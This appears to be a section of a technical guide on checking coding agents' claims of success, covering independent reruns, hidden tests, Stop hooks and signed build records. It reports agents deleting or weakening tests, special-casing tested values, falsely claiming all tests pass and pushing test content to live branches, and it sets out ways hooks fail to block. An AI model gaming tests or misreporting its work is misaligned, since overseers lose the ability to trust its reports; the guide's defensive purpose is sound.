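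Counting tests can reveal that an agent removed one, but not that it weakened an assertion. *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026) describes both cases. In one, an agent that couldn't repair a test case removed it and reported a 100% pass rate for the rest. In the other, the agent replaced an assertion that a value equals 5 with one that accepts any nonzero number.

The drawback is that somebody has to approve a lower number whenever the team deletes a test for a good reason. A sudden drop in duration is a weaker signal, because a cache or a faster machine also shortens a run. It should prompt a warning rather than block a merge. Jeon's 48-second run is a good reason to watch run times, but one case doesn't show how often such a warning would be right.

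### Rerun the command on a clean copy

An independent rerun replaces the agent's account of a test with a record that another program made:

```bash
commit=$(git rev-parse HEAD)
git worktree add --detach ../clean "$commit" || exit 1
cd ../clean || exit 1
pytest; code=$?
echo "$commit pytest $code" >> ../results.log
exit "$code"
```

Without the first two `exit 1` commands, a failed copy could leave pytest running in the agent's own folder. The copy matters because a fix may depend on files the agent never committed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* adds that a test can pass because a remote cache happens to hold something it needs, so a fresh container is safer than a fresh folder.

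Recording which commit each check ran on prevents an old pass from counting for newer code. The system in *StatePortal* (2026) discards every earlier pass when the agent edits a source file, then reruns the checks on the final version.

A rerun can't tell whether the code earned its pass. Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, gave three Claude models tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions. In 55 runs a model passed anyway, each time by writing a special case for the altered test. All 55 also passed when Ghosh reran the same tests in a fresh container, so a rerun alone would have caught none of them. Other methods did better:

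| Method | Special cases caught, of 55 | Honest runs flagged, of 202 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules applied to the recorded commands, files and network use | 27 | 5 |
| AI judge reading the full record | 55 | 5 |
| AI judge reading only the agent's final report | 55 | 5 |

One rule searched the agent's code for values from the tests. It would flag `if total == 100`, but it missed special cases for common values such as zero. The judge's task was easier than it might appear from these numbers, because all 55 final reports disclosed the special case when Ghosh asked for a report. The judge might do worse with reports that don't disclose it.

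Most teams already pay for a CI server that independently tests every change, so they need only use its result, rather than the agent's summary, to decide whether a change succeeded. How much this reduces errors is unknown. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* found no controlled estimate of the effect of requiring a successful run before work proceeds.

### Protect the tests and hide some of them

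Making tests read-only stops an agent from editing them. In an experiment on SWE-bench tasks, Zhong and colleagues found that this preserved performance on ordinary tasks, but agents could still write code that special-cased the tests. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero, but the agents solved fewer ordinary tasks. A team can avoid part of that trade-off by showing the agent most of the tests and holding back a few.

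Restoring the test files before the final run has much the same effect as making them read-only, but the restore must also remove new files that could affect the tests. For example, pytest automatically loads a file called `conftest.py`, and an agent could add one that skips tests.

Held-out tests matter because agents are poor at checking their own work. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied ten agents that nearly always checked their solutions. The checks exposed 61% of the wrong solutions. When a check found no error, the solution was right only 52% of the time.

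Hidden tests can also be wrong. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Codex reported in 11 of 36 steps that the task was complete with all tests passing, while fewer than half of the hidden tests passed. But a rules file contained an instruction to add a feature that the tasks didn't request, and the hidden tests were based on the author's view of which instruction should take priority. Someone therefore has to write hidden tests from the requirements and examine their failures, which makes this one of the more labor-intensive safeguards.

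### Read the state back

When an agent says it published an image, saved a file or created a table, somebody can check directly whether it did. At TELUS, a query to the image store would have revealed that images were missing, whatever the exit code was.

The query needs to show that the change is new. If yesterday's image has the same name, finding an image by that name doesn't show that it is new, so the check should compare its digest, a fingerprint of the contents. *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes a separate checker for agents that operate apps through the screen. The checker looks at new screenshots and requires evidence that the agent made the change and that protected values stayed the same.

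Reading the state back takes one query and sometimes a short wait, because a new image may take a few seconds to appear. The evidence for this method comes mostly from incidents and system designs. Advani's 3% rate for the phone company, whose customers could test the service themselves, is only suggestive. The method also can't check claims about tests, because tests leave no lasting change to inspect.

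### Block the agent from finishing

A hook is a command that the program around a coding agent runs automatically at a fixed point, such as when the agent tries to finish. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) notes that OpenHands, an open-source agent, has hooks that can stop the agent from finishing or require tests, and that Cursor and Windsurf have hooks that run when the agent stops.

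In Claude Code this is a Stop hook, and its exit codes have an unusual meaning. According to Anthropic's reference page, 2 sends the agent back to work, while 1 lets it finish. But pytest returns 1 when a test fails, so a hook that contains only `pytest` doesn't block an agent whose tests fail. This version does:

```bash
#!/bin/bash
pytest > test.log 2>&1; code=$?
[ "$code" -eq 0 ] && exit 0
echo "pytest returned $code; see test.log" >&2
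exit 2
```

The same page describes several other ways in which a Stop hook can fail to stop anything:

| What happens | Can the agent finish? |
|---|---|
| The hook returns 2 | No |
| The hook returns 1 | Yes |
| The script is missing or its path is mistyped | Yes |
| The script exceeds its time limit | Yes |
| The hook returns 2 with no normal output, and its error message says that a file is missing | Yes |
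| The hook has already sent the agent back eight times in a row, with no tool call in between | Yes |

As the fifth row shows, a hook that relays pytest's own error messages could let the agent finish when a test fails because it can't find a file. The script above avoids this by printing a fixed message.

The best measurement of a blocking hook comes from a study of outdated libraries, not tests. In *YUL*, Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) used a hook that blocked agents from declaring an old version of an outside library and told them which version to use. Claude Opus 5.5 ended on the latest version in 39 of the 42 runs in which it first chose an old one (93%), and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 52 of 54 (96%). A failing test is a harder problem because its message doesn't include the answer. The researchers argue that hooks are more reliable than instructions, which is plausible, but their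 experiment compared the hook with no hook, not with an instruction.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, measured a softer kind of gate. When an agent tried to finish, a message rejected its work and told it to continue, but no command had to pass. The alternative was a separate model that reviewed the work and returned its findings. The table gives average gains across seven models, in percentage points of tasks solved:

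| Design | Gain on Terminal-Bench | Cost | Gain on SWE-bench | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message rejecting the work | 2.1–6.0 | 1.60–1.76 times | 4.1–6.2 | 1.48–1.56 times |
| Review by a separate model | 5.9–9.5 | 1.13–1.25 times | 3.9–6.6 | 1.00–1.04 times |

Such a message also makes agents recheck work that was already right, which can do damage. In one run, a request to recheck led Kimi K2.7 Code to push test content to live branches and leave it there. The task failed, although the same model had passed it without the request. A hook that runs the tests avoids this problem when the tests pass, because it lets the agent finish.

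The project's own tests are a better condition for stopping an agent than a script the agent wrote itself. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) tested rules that stop an agent once a check has passed. When the check could be a script written by the agent, Qwen3.6-27B's solve rate fell by 8.7 or 5.7 percentage points, depending on the rule.

Computing whether the condition is met, instead of asking a model, also helps. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) used a hook that required a program to be at least as fast as the original in every test scenario. The one time a model judged the result, it accepted a premature claim that a person later overturned. Agentic Software Engineering's *Verify*, a practitioners' guide, likewise recommends using Stop hooks and asking for test output instead of a claim, but it doesn't evaluate these practices.

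### What a signed build record proves

in-toto is a framework for signing a record of each step in a build. A record typically lists the command and the fingerprints of the files that went in and came out. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a specification that grades how far people can trust such records, which it calls provenance. SLSA's *Build* page sets out three levels above zero:

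| Level | Requirement | Protects mainly against |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A record of how the package was built | Mistakes |
| 2 | A signed record from a hosted build service | Tampering after the build |
| 3 | A hardened build service | Tampering during the build |

These records can settle some of the claims that agents make. If an agent says a package contains the latest fix, the record shows which source the package came from. If the agent never ran the build, there is no record.

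But a build step can be written so that it never fails. If the build script contains `pytest || true`, the step succeeds even when the tests fail, and the service signs an accurate record that the script ran. That record can meet SLSA level 3. SignPath, a company that provides signing, says in its documentation page *slsa attestations* that the quality of the source code, "including build scripts", remains up to the publisher. The higher levels also take more work to set up, so a team worried mainly about false successes should fix its exit codes first.

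### "Fixed, 40 tests pass"

Suppose a customer reports that the web shop charges no tax. An agent repairs this for ordinary orders but not for discounted ones. It also adds a test, which asserts only that the total is above zero. The project now has 40 tests, and the agent runs:

```bash
pytest -x | grep collected     # prints "collected 40 items", returns 0
```

The `-x` option stops pytest at the first failure. The twelfth test checks that an order of 100 with a 10% discount costs 108 after tax, but the result is 90, so the test fails and the other 28 don't run. pytest returns 1, but `grep` finds the word "collected" and returns 0, and the agent writes "Fixed, 40 tests pass."

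| Safeguard | What it reports |
|---|---|
| New test on the unfixed code | The test passes without the fix, so it can't detect the missing tax |
| Planted fault | If the CI server uses the same command, the fault gets through; if it runs plain `pytest`, the gate blocks the fault |
| Count | 12 results, 40 expected |
| Independent rerun of `pytest` | Exit code 1 at the agent's commit; 39 passed, 1 failed |
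| Hidden tests | Ordinary orders pass, discounted orders fail |
| Reading the state back | On a test server, the discounted order costs 90 instead of 108 |
| Stop hook | "pytest returned 1", and the agent has to continue |
| Signed build record | A valid signature for the commit and the build script, with no warning |

Rerunning the agent's exact command would return 0 again, so the team has to choose the command in advance. FaithDetector might also flag the claim, because the transcript shows that pytest collected 40 tests but not that any passed.

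The rerun and the count take the least effort of the safeguards here, and together they correct both halves of the report. But they depend on the twelfth test, which covers discounted orders. Without it, all the tests could pass, and only the hidden tests or the price on the test server would reveal the fault.

### When the safeguard is void

Every safeguard is a check, so it can fail in the same ways as the checks it protects. The Stop hook that runs only `pytest` is an example. Adding a second safeguard to watch the first wouldn't solve this, because the second could fail in the same ways.

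A team can test a safeguard by causing a failure on purpose and checking whether the safeguard catches it. For example, the team can break a test and ask the agent to finish, remove a test from the run and look for a wrong count, or delete an image and repeat the query that looks for it. A successful check shows only that the safeguard caught that failure on that day, so the team has to repeat these checks.

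Choosing safeguards that share few parts also helps. A rerun and a Stop hook both depend on pytest and can miss the same fault, whereas reading a price from the test server doesn't use pytest. No study has measured how much protection such combinations add.

### False alarms

Ghosh's fixed rules caught 49% of the special cases and flagged 2.5% of the honest runs. Whether people would find them useful depends on how common special cases are:

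| Changes with a special case, of 1,000 | Caught | Honest changes flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 24 | 29% |
| 200 | 98 | 20 | 83% |

The two starting numbers are invented. At the lower number, most alarms are false, so a reviewer would have some reason to stop reading them. In Ghosh's study, all five flags on honest runs were real attempts to use the network, so they might still have interested a security team.

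It is sensible to block a change on exact results, such as an exit code or a missing test, and to send someone a warning about weaker signals, such as a short run. This judgement is based on the arithmetic and on how people treat failing checks. These experiments tested agents on separate tasks, so they can't show whether developers would start ignoring the alarms after a few months.

### Agents that satisfy only the letter

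An agent may also pass a new check without doing the work it was meant to verify. If a test must fail on the old code, the agent can write one that fails for an irrelevant reason. If 40 tests must run, it can replace a difficult test with an empty one.

Hidden tests are the best safeguard so far, because an agent can't special-case an input it doesn't know. They lose some value each time the agent learns a test result. *Unlocking Model Potentials Through Adaptive Multi-Agent Scaffolding for Efficient Issue Resolution* (2026) describes a system that shows the agent writing the fix only whether each test passed, not the test's code. That makes it harder to copy an expected value, but Ma and colleagues' agents also saw only test names and results, and some still implemented the behaviour in the demo page instead of the library. Running the hidden tests once, after the agent has finished, reveals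 less, and the team can then replace any test whose result it has to share.
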